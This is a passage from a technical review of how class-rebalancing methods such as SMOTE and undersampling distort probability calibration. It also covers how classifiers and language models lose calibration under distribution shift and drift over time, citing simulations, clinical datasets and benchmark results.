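For example, if one patient is 60 years old with a blood pressure of 140, a neighbour is 70 with a pressure of 160, and λ is 0.3, the invented patient is 63 with a pressure of 146. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced the method.

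Undersampling selects cases by class alone, so it changes p(y) but not p(x|y). Oversampling also leaves p(x|y) the same on average, though the copies add no information. SMOTE changes p(x|y) because it can create minority cases where no real ones occur.

For a pure label shift, the log-odds formula given earlier predicts the resulting error. If a share π of the original cases are positive, balancing the classes raises every log-odds by log((1 − π)/π), which is 4.6 when 1% of cases are positive, 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%.

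### Logistic regression behaves as predicted

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated data with 1%, 10% or 30% positive cases. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 cases and 3 to 24 features. This made 24 scenarios in all, and they repeated each one 2,000 times. They used ordinary logistic regression and a version that penalizes large coefficients.

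The main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With resampling, they were −4.5 or lower when 1% of cases were positive, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%, close to the predicted −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85.

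Resampling didn't improve the ranking of cases either. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Resampling never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, of which 20% were malignant. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it; the value expected from the class proportions in the training data is −1.44. By the same arithmetic, when a model trained on balanced classes predicts a 90% risk of cancer, the actual risk is about 68%. On a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones, using the resampled models to treat every woman with a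 predicted risk above 30% would have been worse than treating nobody.

### Flexible models and hospital data

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to more flexible models. These included support vector machines, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones). Two other algorithms had built-in undersampling. The 18 scenarios had 50%, 20% or 2% positive cases.

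When the minority class made up 20% of the data, four of the six algorithms were well calibrated without resampling, and nearly every rebalanced model overestimated risk. At 2%, rebalancing raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19. A model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have scored 0.02. A random forest trained on oversampled data often stayed well calibrated, but on real records from an intensive care unit, all the rebalanced models, including this one, overestimated the risk of death.

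Carriero and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adding a constant to the log-odds. This corrected the average predicted probability but couldn't change the calibration slope, which is the factor the log-odds must be multiplied by to correct their spread. At 2% positive cases, a support vector machine trained with SMOTE had a slope of 0.16, so the differences between its log-odds were about six times too large. A shift in class proportions alone would have left the slope at 1.

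The largest test on real data is *Tipping the Balance*, by Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026). They retrained models for ten clinical tasks using data on 605,842 patients, with positive rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE, while Brier scores worsened, rising by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model for undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184 but left the AUC at 0.83, so a developer who checked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the damage.

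Their calibration intercepts can also be used to check how closely each method resembles a pure label shift. For four of the tasks, the table compares these intercepts with the one predicted from the class proportions.

| Task and model | Predicted by label shift | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
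| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling produces close to the predicted shift for every model. Oversampling does so for three of the four models, and SMOTE only for logistic regression. With gradient boosting, SMOTE produces about a tenth of the predicted shift. The comparison is less useful for tasks such as predicting cardiovascular death, where the model was already badly calibrated without resampling.

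### A formula that reverses undersampling

Since undersampling is a known label shift, a developer can reverse it without any new data. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, adapted the general correction to this case. Let β be the share of majority cases that the developer kept, and s the probability from the model trained on what remained. Discarding majority cases divided their number by 1/β everywhere in feature space, so the odds of the minority class are too high by that factor. Multiplying the odds by β gives

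$$\hat{p} = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

Suppose a developer keeps 3% of the majority cases and the model gives an input a score of 0.984. The odds are 0.984/0.016, or 61.5. Multiplying the odds by 0.03 gives 1.85, which corresponds to a probability of 65%.

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested a similar correction on simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial. The uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected ones generally did better, for both logistic regression and tree-based models.

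### Why the formula fails after SMOTE

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the correction to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The average expected calibration error, measured on the predicted probability of the minority class, did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after), but on census data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, reduced the average error to 0.026.

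Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes p(x|y) for the minority class, while the formula can only undo a change in p(y). Suppose, for example, that a disease has a common form and a rare form, far apart in feature space, and the training data contain only three patients with the rare form. Each of these patients has only two neighbours with the same form, so the other three of their five nearest neighbours have the common form. About 60% of the cases that SMOTE creates from these patients will lie between the two forms, where everyone may be healthy.

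If that gap contains 50 healthy people and SMOTE adds 200 invented patients, a model that fits the new data will predict an 80% chance of disease there. If SMOTE has made the minority class ten times as large overall, the formula divides the odds of 4 by 10, which leaves a 29% predicted chance of disease where the true chance is zero. No single factor applied to all the odds can correct this, because SMOTE has changed the likelihood ratio in the gap.

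The results for plain oversampling suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Copying cases doesn't create new kinds of patients, yet with gradient boosting, oversampling produced less than a third of the predicted shift in the model for death within 48 hours. A likely reason is that flexible models fit the copies too closely. A tree can isolate a patient who appears 20 times in a small region and raise the predicted risk only there, so new patients outside that region get much the same prediction as before. SMOTE's cases are more spread out but still lie close to real ones. With either method, the formula would correct for an increase in predicted risk that most new patients didn't get.

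This would also explain why SMOTE did so little damage in Liu's experiments before any correction. The results below are averaged over the five datasets and two kinds of tree model.

| Training method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
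| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Liu ran the formula only on the SMOTE models. Running it on the oversampled models too would show how much of the failure comes from interpolation and how much from close fitting.

### Failures after plain undersampling

The formula assumes that the model has learned the correct probabilities for the undersampled data. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) found that random forests often don't learn them. They trained random forests to predict human-caused wildfires in part of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training cases, each covering a ten-kilometre square on one day, contained a fire. They varied the share of fireless cases they kept and the number of features each tree could consider at a split, then applied the formula. Neither setting should affect the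 expected total number of fires, but the largest estimate of that total was more than 40% above the smallest.

One cause is that the formula magnifies small differences between high scores. In a simulation with β at 0.03, the top score was 0.984 for a forest that considered ten features at each split and 0.952 for one that considered two. The formula turns these scores into 65% and 37%, because the odds behind the first are about three times as high. The two forests' average predictions were almost the same before the correction but differed by 4.9% afterwards.

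The other cause is bias in the trees themselves. In simulations, single trees grown until they made no training errors overestimated the minority class by up to 23%, although many researchers expect trees to neglect that class. The bias depended on the class proportions in the training data, so it changed with β. But in some of the wildfire models, a higher β lowered the estimated number of fires instead of raising it.

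Platt scaling, a common alternative, learns its correction from labelled data with the original class proportions. It fits a logistic regression with the model's score s as the only input, so it assumes that the true log-odds are a straight-line function of s. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove that this can't work if the model has learned the undersampled data perfectly. In that case

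$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\beta + \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

and the right-hand side is a curve in s. Moving from a score of 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the log-odds, and moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.4. A straight line can't follow so steep a rise at the end, and in the simulations Platt scaling severely underestimated the risk of the likeliest positives. Using log(s/(1 − s)) as the input instead of s solves the problem.

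If the model pushes its probabilities towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped pattern, Platt scaling works but the formula fails. The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, in simulations where 2.1% of cases were positive and each learned method had a million training cases. The flexible version replaces the straight line with a smooth curve.

| Fault in the undersampled model | Formula | Platt scaling | Platt on log-odds | Flexible Platt on log-odds | Isotonic regression |
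|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pushes towards 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Pushes towards 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

An error of 5.69 points is very large when the average risk is 2.1%. The formula is the best choice only if the model is faultless, and a developer can't count on that. Learning the correction from data is usually practical after undersampling, because the discarded majority cases are still available.

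### When rebalancing helps

Some models rank cases better after rebalancing. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with 2% positive cases, undersampling raised the AUC of the support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of the random forest from 0.78 to 0.82. But plain logistic regression reached 0.84 without resampling, so undersampling only brought the support vector machine level with a simpler model. XGBoost got worse under every resampling method.

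Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain. Undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. The dataset had 3.7 million measurements, about 68,000 of them positive, so plenty of data remained after undersampling. However, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Undersampling might still be worthwhile if staff only needed to know which patients to check first. It also makes training on very large datasets much faster.

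In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the average AUC by 0.017. Class weights, which make errors on the minority class count for more during training, achieved about two thirds of that gain and damaged calibration less. Platt scaling repaired the SMOTE models' calibration but eliminated their gain in AUC, partly because it needed 30% of the training data.

The published evidence for SMOTE is weaker than it looks. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in their inventors' own papers, while independent studies found that the gains shrink with strong models and well-chosen thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that in 37% of applications, researchers resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Copies of one patient's record can then end up in both sets, which makes the model look better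 than it is. Resampling also gives the test set artificial class proportions, so checking calibration on it can't reveal the shift to the real proportions.

Another common reason to rebalance is that one kind of error is more serious than the other. A model trained on the original data with 1% positive cases may never give anyone a risk above 50%. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, such models typically detected no positive cases at that threshold. Rebalancing solves this, but so does lowering the threshold. For the ovarian tumours, lowering the threshold from 50% to 19% had much the same effect as resampling, and each approach detected roughly 70% to 75% of cancers.

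Balancing the classes and keeping the threshold at 50% also implies a weighting of errors that nobody chose. At 1% prevalence, it amounts to treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With calibrated probabilities, a hospital can instead set the threshold based on how bad it considers each error, as in the blood-test example.

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) conclude in *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* that the benefit of undersampling depends on the sample size, the degree of imbalance, how much the classifier varies from one training set to another, and the probability of the minority class at the given input. Andersen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, stopping at one minority case for every four majority cases instead of balancing the classes fully. At 1% prevalence, this would shift the log-odds by 3.2, compared with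 4.6 for full balancing.

### Imbalance without a shift

Class imbalance can leave a model with very few minority cases to learn from, even when the imbalance is the same in training and in use and so is not a shift. In one of Carriero and colleagues' scenarios, 2% of 1,797 training cases were positive, or about 36 patients. If a tenth of them had an unusual form of the disease, the model would have to learn that form from three or four people. It could then confidently classify new patients with that form as healthy, even though the class proportions in training were right. Intharah and colleagues list such small isolated groups among the reasons imbalanced data are hard to learn from, along with overlap between the classes and a shortage of minority examples.

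Repeating an experiment helps distinguish errors caused by scarce data from errors caused by a shift. With 36 positive cases and no resampling, the calibration curves varied widely between simulated datasets, but the intercepts centred on zero. The two algorithms with built-in undersampling overestimated risk every time, with very little variation. More patients would reduce the variation in the first group of models but would not correct the overestimation in the second, because a larger balanced sample still has the wrong class proportions.

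Label shift and a small training set are harder to separate as causes in a single dataset. One of Liu's datasets had 70 majority cases for every minority case, and undersampling it to about 50 cases raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a random forest trained on another balanced sample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't rule out label shift. A model that learned nothing and gave everyone a 50% risk would have an error of 0.486 on this dataset, so the shift alone could account for the increase. Training on 50 cases with the original proportions would not separate the two causes, since only about one of them would be a minority case. A better test would be to undersample a much larger dataset with the same imbalance, which would keep the shift but leave enough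 cases for training.

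## Experiments that measure confidence on shifted data

Other experiments change the test data rather than rebalancing the training set. They keep the trained model fixed and check whether its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

### Corrupted images and scrambled advertising data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of model confidence on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. The true labels and the class proportions stayed the same.

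The study compared several ways of obtaining a confidence score. The simplest takes the highest probability from a single network. Temperature scaling adjusts that probability using clean held-out images. Dropout repeats the prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the results. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

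They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, using a dataset of 37 million examples. They replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates to imitate categories, such as product codes, that appear and vanish over time. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across all shifted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Adverts |
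|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on lightly corrupted images but lost much of its benefit on heavily corrupted ones. On the advertising data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it.

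Ensembles did best on images. Networks with different starting points tend to make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging lowers confidence where it should be lower. If half the networks give "cat" 0.99 and the other half give "dog" 0.99, the average is about 0.5 for each. Ovadia and colleagues found that the ensemble's greater total size alone did not explain the gain, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, the ensemble ranked the examples better than a single network did, but its ECE was no lower.

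Good results on ordinary test data didn't predict good results under shift. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's parameters had the lowest accuracy on normal images, but it made far fewer high-confidence errors than the other methods on heavily rotated or displaced digits. The method was hard to train on larger datasets.

Some tests in the same paper instead measure whether a model can recognise that none of its labels apply. In one, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on ten types of bacteria and tested it on a mixture of those ten and 60 others, for which it had no correct label. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

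Blurring an image makes it unfamiliar to a model trained on sharp images, but it also removes information, so even a model trained on blurred images would make more errors on them. That model could learn to be less confident, though, so comparing its calibration with the original model's on the same blurred images would show how much of the overconfidence comes from unfamiliarity. Researchers can make this comparison in image experiments because they know exactly what the training set contained.

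### Unfamiliar ages, breeds and species

Real target data usually differ from the source in more natural ways than added blur. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), Li and Hoiem left whole subgroups out of the training data, then tested on them. As with the white dogs, the mix of subgroups within each class changes. The table compares an 18-layer network's results on familiar and unfamiliar subgroups.

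| Task | Left out of training | Error rate, familiar / unfamiliar | ECE, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | Ages under 18 and over 59 | 2.8% / 14.7% | 0.013 / 0.109 |
| Cat or dog | 3 cat breeds and 5 dog breeds | 1.6% / 9.5% | 0.010 / 0.078 |
| Four groups of animals | Half of the species categories | 10.4% / 29.1% | 0.048 / 0.187 |

For faces of unfamiliar ages, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. Average confidence fell only from about 98.5% to 96%, if the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, so that its average confidence equaled its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions made with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for unfamiliar ages as for familiar ones.

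A fourth task had a much milder shift. Li and Hoiem trained a network to detect objects in one collection of Flickr photographs and tested it on another Flickr collection. ECE rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

On the first three tasks, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 64% to 75% for familiar subgroups but by only 20% to 37% for unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of ten calibrated networks reduced ECE by 29% to 57% for unfamiliar subgroups, but the ECE for unfamiliar faces was still 0.077, about six times the uncorrected ECE for familiar faces.

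Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature for inputs that looked novel. The validation data contained almost nothing novel, so the fitted weight on novelty was usually zero. When they supplied the missing examples of the shift by tuning the method on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, it achieved a lower log loss (0.297) than an ensemble tuned on the same data (0.313).

Because the models were never trained on the unfamiliar subgroups, the experiment can't show whether those subgroups are also harder to classify. It may be harder to tell boys from girls than men from women, even for a model trained on many examples of children. Repeating the experiment with the familiar and unfamiliar subgroups swapped would help to answer this.

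Some more recent models, such as the ConvNeXt network that Hekler and colleagues measured, are underconfident on unshifted data. If a shift slightly lowered such a model's accuracy but left its confidence unchanged, its average confidence would be closer to its accuracy.

The length of training also affects calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that image networks and an eight-billion-parameter language model were best calibrated early in training or fine-tuning. Calibration then got worse, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their remedy, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities. A second penalty uses how close each input is to the typical features of each class in the early model. On corrupted CIFAR images, EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every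 level of corruption.

### Confidence trained on mathematics and tested elsewhere

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities of the words in its answer or from a number the model writes. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to write this number, using 30,000 mathematics problems. The model gives one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The reward for the first depends on how close it is to the success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the reward for the second depends on whether that particular answer is right.

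They then tested the models on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong). The table shows results for a model with 30 billion parameters. One comparison model received rewards only for correct answers. Another, CoCA-lite, learned to state its confidence before answering.

| Questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, CoCA-lite | ECE, CALIBER |
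|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.183 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.756 | 0.399 |

CoCA-lite's figures fit a model that reports about 80% confidence whatever the question. Its accuracy was 83% on mathematics, 61% on GPQA and 5% on SimpleQA, and in each case the ECE is almost exactly the gap between that accuracy and 80%. Its confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Such a model looks calibrated only where its accuracy happens to match its fixed confidence, which would explain why CoCA-lite looks as well calibrated as CALIBER on mathematics.

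CALIBER's result on GPQA shows that a model can stay well calibrated on a new subject even when its accuracy drops sharply. Accuracy on TriviaQA was almost the same, yet the ECE was four times as high, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration. Perhaps confidence learned from mathematical reasoning transfers better to science problems than to recalling facts. But a smaller model with seven billion parameters didn't show this pattern. Its ECE was 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.028 on mathematics.

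Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets, so that the first confidence was trained on single answers and the second on groups of attempts. For the smaller model, this barely changed the ECE on mathematics (0.024 instead of 0.028) but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. Calibration on familiar data was again a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. The researchers also used the mathematics test questions to choose which version of each model to evaluate, which probably makes the mathematics figures slightly too favourable.

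The comparison between mathematics and the other datasets doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because subject, question format and difficulty all change together. The other datasets are also known to be new only relative to the 30,000 problems used to train the model's confidence. The model first learned from a much larger collection of text, which developers rarely publish and which may well contain trivia questions like those in the test. Questions about events after training are clearly new to the model, but most other "shifted" benchmarks may be little more than sets of harder questions.

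### Difficulty without a known shift

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong link between difficulty and overconfidence in 11 commercial and open models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 59%, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

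Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It can arise without any shift, because confidence often changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy and confidence are both 75% on questions of average difficulty, but its confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy when difficulty changes. Its confidence will be 85% on easy questions with 95% accuracy, and 65% on hard questions with 55% accuracy.

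The question sets in the study differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. They gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. The models reported 34% confidence on average for the one-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

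Between these two ranges, the true probability rises by 82 points, but confidence rises by only 46. On a straight line through the two averages, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. If models followed this line, they would look overconfident on any dataset where their accuracy was below 66%, even one drawn from their training distribution.

The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable chance of success falls. A value of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 80% and an average true probability of 53%.

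Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan but changed the scoring rule for LifeEval afterwards, and they describe the comparison of difficulty across the other question sets as post hoc. They also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable format, which reduced the law school set from 230 questions to 86.

Results from a different measure of confidence support the same conclusion. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine models on mathematics and question answering, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' word probabilities rose substantially as accuracy fell.

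### Post-training and chat format

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which predicts the next word of a text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer in conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on the same multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

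The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned ones, although accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the ECE further, to 0.220. The effect of instruction tuning varied widely between models. In plain text, it raised the ECE of the largest Llama model from 0.057 to 0.080 and that of a small Gemma model from 0.062 to 0.384.

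Greater difficulty can't explain these increases, because the questions were the same and accuracy improved. Distribution shift might explain part of the first increase, since instruction tuning adds training data that may differ greatly from exam questions. It explains the second poorly, because the instruction-tuned models were trained on chat format. Chat format should therefore be a smaller shift for them than plain text, yet it made their calibration worse.

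Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration.

Post-training for reasoning can have a similar effect. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the larger model only for correct answers to mathematics problems raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 53% to 57%, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.298 to 0.418. Comparing an older base model on familiar data with a newer chat model on unfamiliar data would therefore mix the effects of post-training and distribution shift.

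### Changing the training data but not the test questions

One can separate the effect of shift from that of difficulty by holding the test questions fixed and varying the fine-tuning or calibration data. Xie and colleagues' results allow this comparison, although they didn't present them that way. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on easy or challenging school science questions. The table gives the model's ECE with ordinary fine-tuning and with EUA-Cal.

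| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Easy questions | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Easy questions | Challenging questions | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| Challenging questions | Challenging questions | 0.172 | 0.036 |

The ordinary model's ECE is nearly three times as high on challenging questions as on easy ones (first two rows). About nine tenths of that increase remains when a model is fine-tuned on challenging questions (third row), so little of it can be attributed to the shift between training and test questions.

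The mismatch matters much more for EUA-Cal. Its ECE rises by 0.076 between the first two rows, and about three quarters of that increase disappears when the training questions match the test questions. The results do not include a model fine-tuned on challenging questions and tested on easy ones, which would show whether a shift towards easier questions also harms calibration. The comparison also does not measure the effect of Llama's original training data.

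Zollo and colleagues made a similar comparison with their method, BASC, which calibrates a model without labelled answers. It generates two answers to each of several hundred questions and checks whether they agree. Each answer starts with a confidence score, which can be the model's word probabilities or a prediction learned from its internal features. If answers with a score near 0.9 match the second answer only 60% of the time, BASC lowers that score to about 0.6. The table compares the ECE when the calibration questions come from the same dataset as the test questions and when they come from a different one.

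| Source of confidence | Mathematics, same / different dataset | Question answering, same / different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 / 0.101 | 0.293 / 0.290 |
| Word probabilities with BASC | 0.045 / 0.140 | 0.094 / 0.180 |
| Learned score with BASC | 0.046 / 0.095 | 0.119 / 0.157 |

Uncorrected word probabilities don't depend on the calibration questions, so they serve as a control. Their ECE hardly changes, which indicates that the test questions were about equally difficult in both cases. The increases for BASC must then come from the mismatch between calibration and test data. On mathematics, the mismatch made corrected word probabilities worse than uncorrected ones.

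In both studies, the mismatch harmed calibration most where it had been good on matching data, and little or not at all where it had been poor from the start. A correction fitted to one dataset partly captures features of that dataset. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in temperature scaling for language models, and proposes training the model itself to spread its probabilities more widely.

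### Confident errors under small perturbations

Ensembles and repeated answers reveal errors only if the predictions disagree. Some researchers think confident errors are fragile, meaning that a small change to the question would change the answer. Okutomi (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, using 532 yes-or-no factual questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 64% correctly. On 21% of all the questions, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

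Okutomi then gave 40 of the questions that produced confident errors and 40 that produced confident correct answers to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. He added small amounts of random noise to the numerical representation of each question and measured how far the model's internal state moved. The average movement was almost the same for both groups (17.1 and 16.8 in one model, 4.5 for both in another). A smaller test that reworded the questions without changing their meaning gave similar results.

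The finding suggests that some confident errors are stable, but the evidence is limited. The errors came from gpt-4.1-mini, but Okutomi measured the effect of noise in three models that may have answered some of the same questions correctly. With 40 questions in each group, the data also can't rule out a difference of about half a standard deviation. A more direct test would use each model's own confident errors and check whether its answers change.

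If many confident errors are stable, BASC will miss them too, because a model that repeats a wrong answer looks reliable to any method that measures agreement. Zollo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Allowing the model to decline to answer can help. When Okutomi told gpt-4.1-mini to check its reasoning and abstain if necessary, confident errors fell from 21% of all questions to 6%, but the model answered only 57% of the questions.

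## Observations of deployed systems over time and across sites

A hospital that has used the same model for two years may see the model's predictions get worse without knowing why, whereas researchers running an experiment know what they changed. Most published evidence on drift, meaning a shift that builds up over time, comes from medicine, because hospital records usually contain the true outcome eventually.

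Calibration and AUC help narrow down the cause. Pure label shift moves only the calibration intercept of a calibrated two-class model, so if the slope or the AUC changes, something other than the class proportions has changed. A change in the intercept alone is consistent with pure label shift but doesn't prove it.

### Overprediction as an illness becomes rarer

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models that predict kidney injury acquired in hospital. Researchers trained them on admissions from 2003 to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven still ranked patients well, but they overestimated risk. The overestimation grew from year to year for the regression models but stayed small and steady for the random forest and the neural network.

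The models overpredicted as the rate of kidney injury fell, which suggests label shift. But label shift alone would put the log-odds of every calibrated model off by the same amount, and these models drifted by different amounts. Something else must have changed too, unless some of the models were miscalibrated from the start. The study found that the models' calibration diverged when the relation between the predictors and kidney injury changed.

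Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also examined predictions of death within 30 days of admission. Changes in the mix of patients did less harm to the random forest, the neural network and one type of penalised logistic regression than to the other models. The random forest and neural network are flexible models, which in theory should suffer less from covariate shift.

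This evidence has two advantages over most of the evidence below. All the models scored the same patients, so differences between the models can't come from differences in the patients. The researchers also used old records, so the predictions didn't affect anyone's treatment.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of prevalence alone. For 30 medical image tasks, they discarded test images at random within each class until the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Calibration error rose with the imbalance, and temperature scaling didn't fix it. A correction that used the new class proportions kept the error close to zero and reduced wrong decisions by 25% on average. Of 53 recent papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

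That was a simulation in which the images within each class stayed the same by design, so it shows how well a correction can work when label shift holds exactly.

### Four hospital models after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds. Each cell in the table gives the values before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

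| System and predicted outcome | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.02 / −0.18 / −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.01 / −0.21 / −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 | −0.01 / −0.09 / −0.17 |
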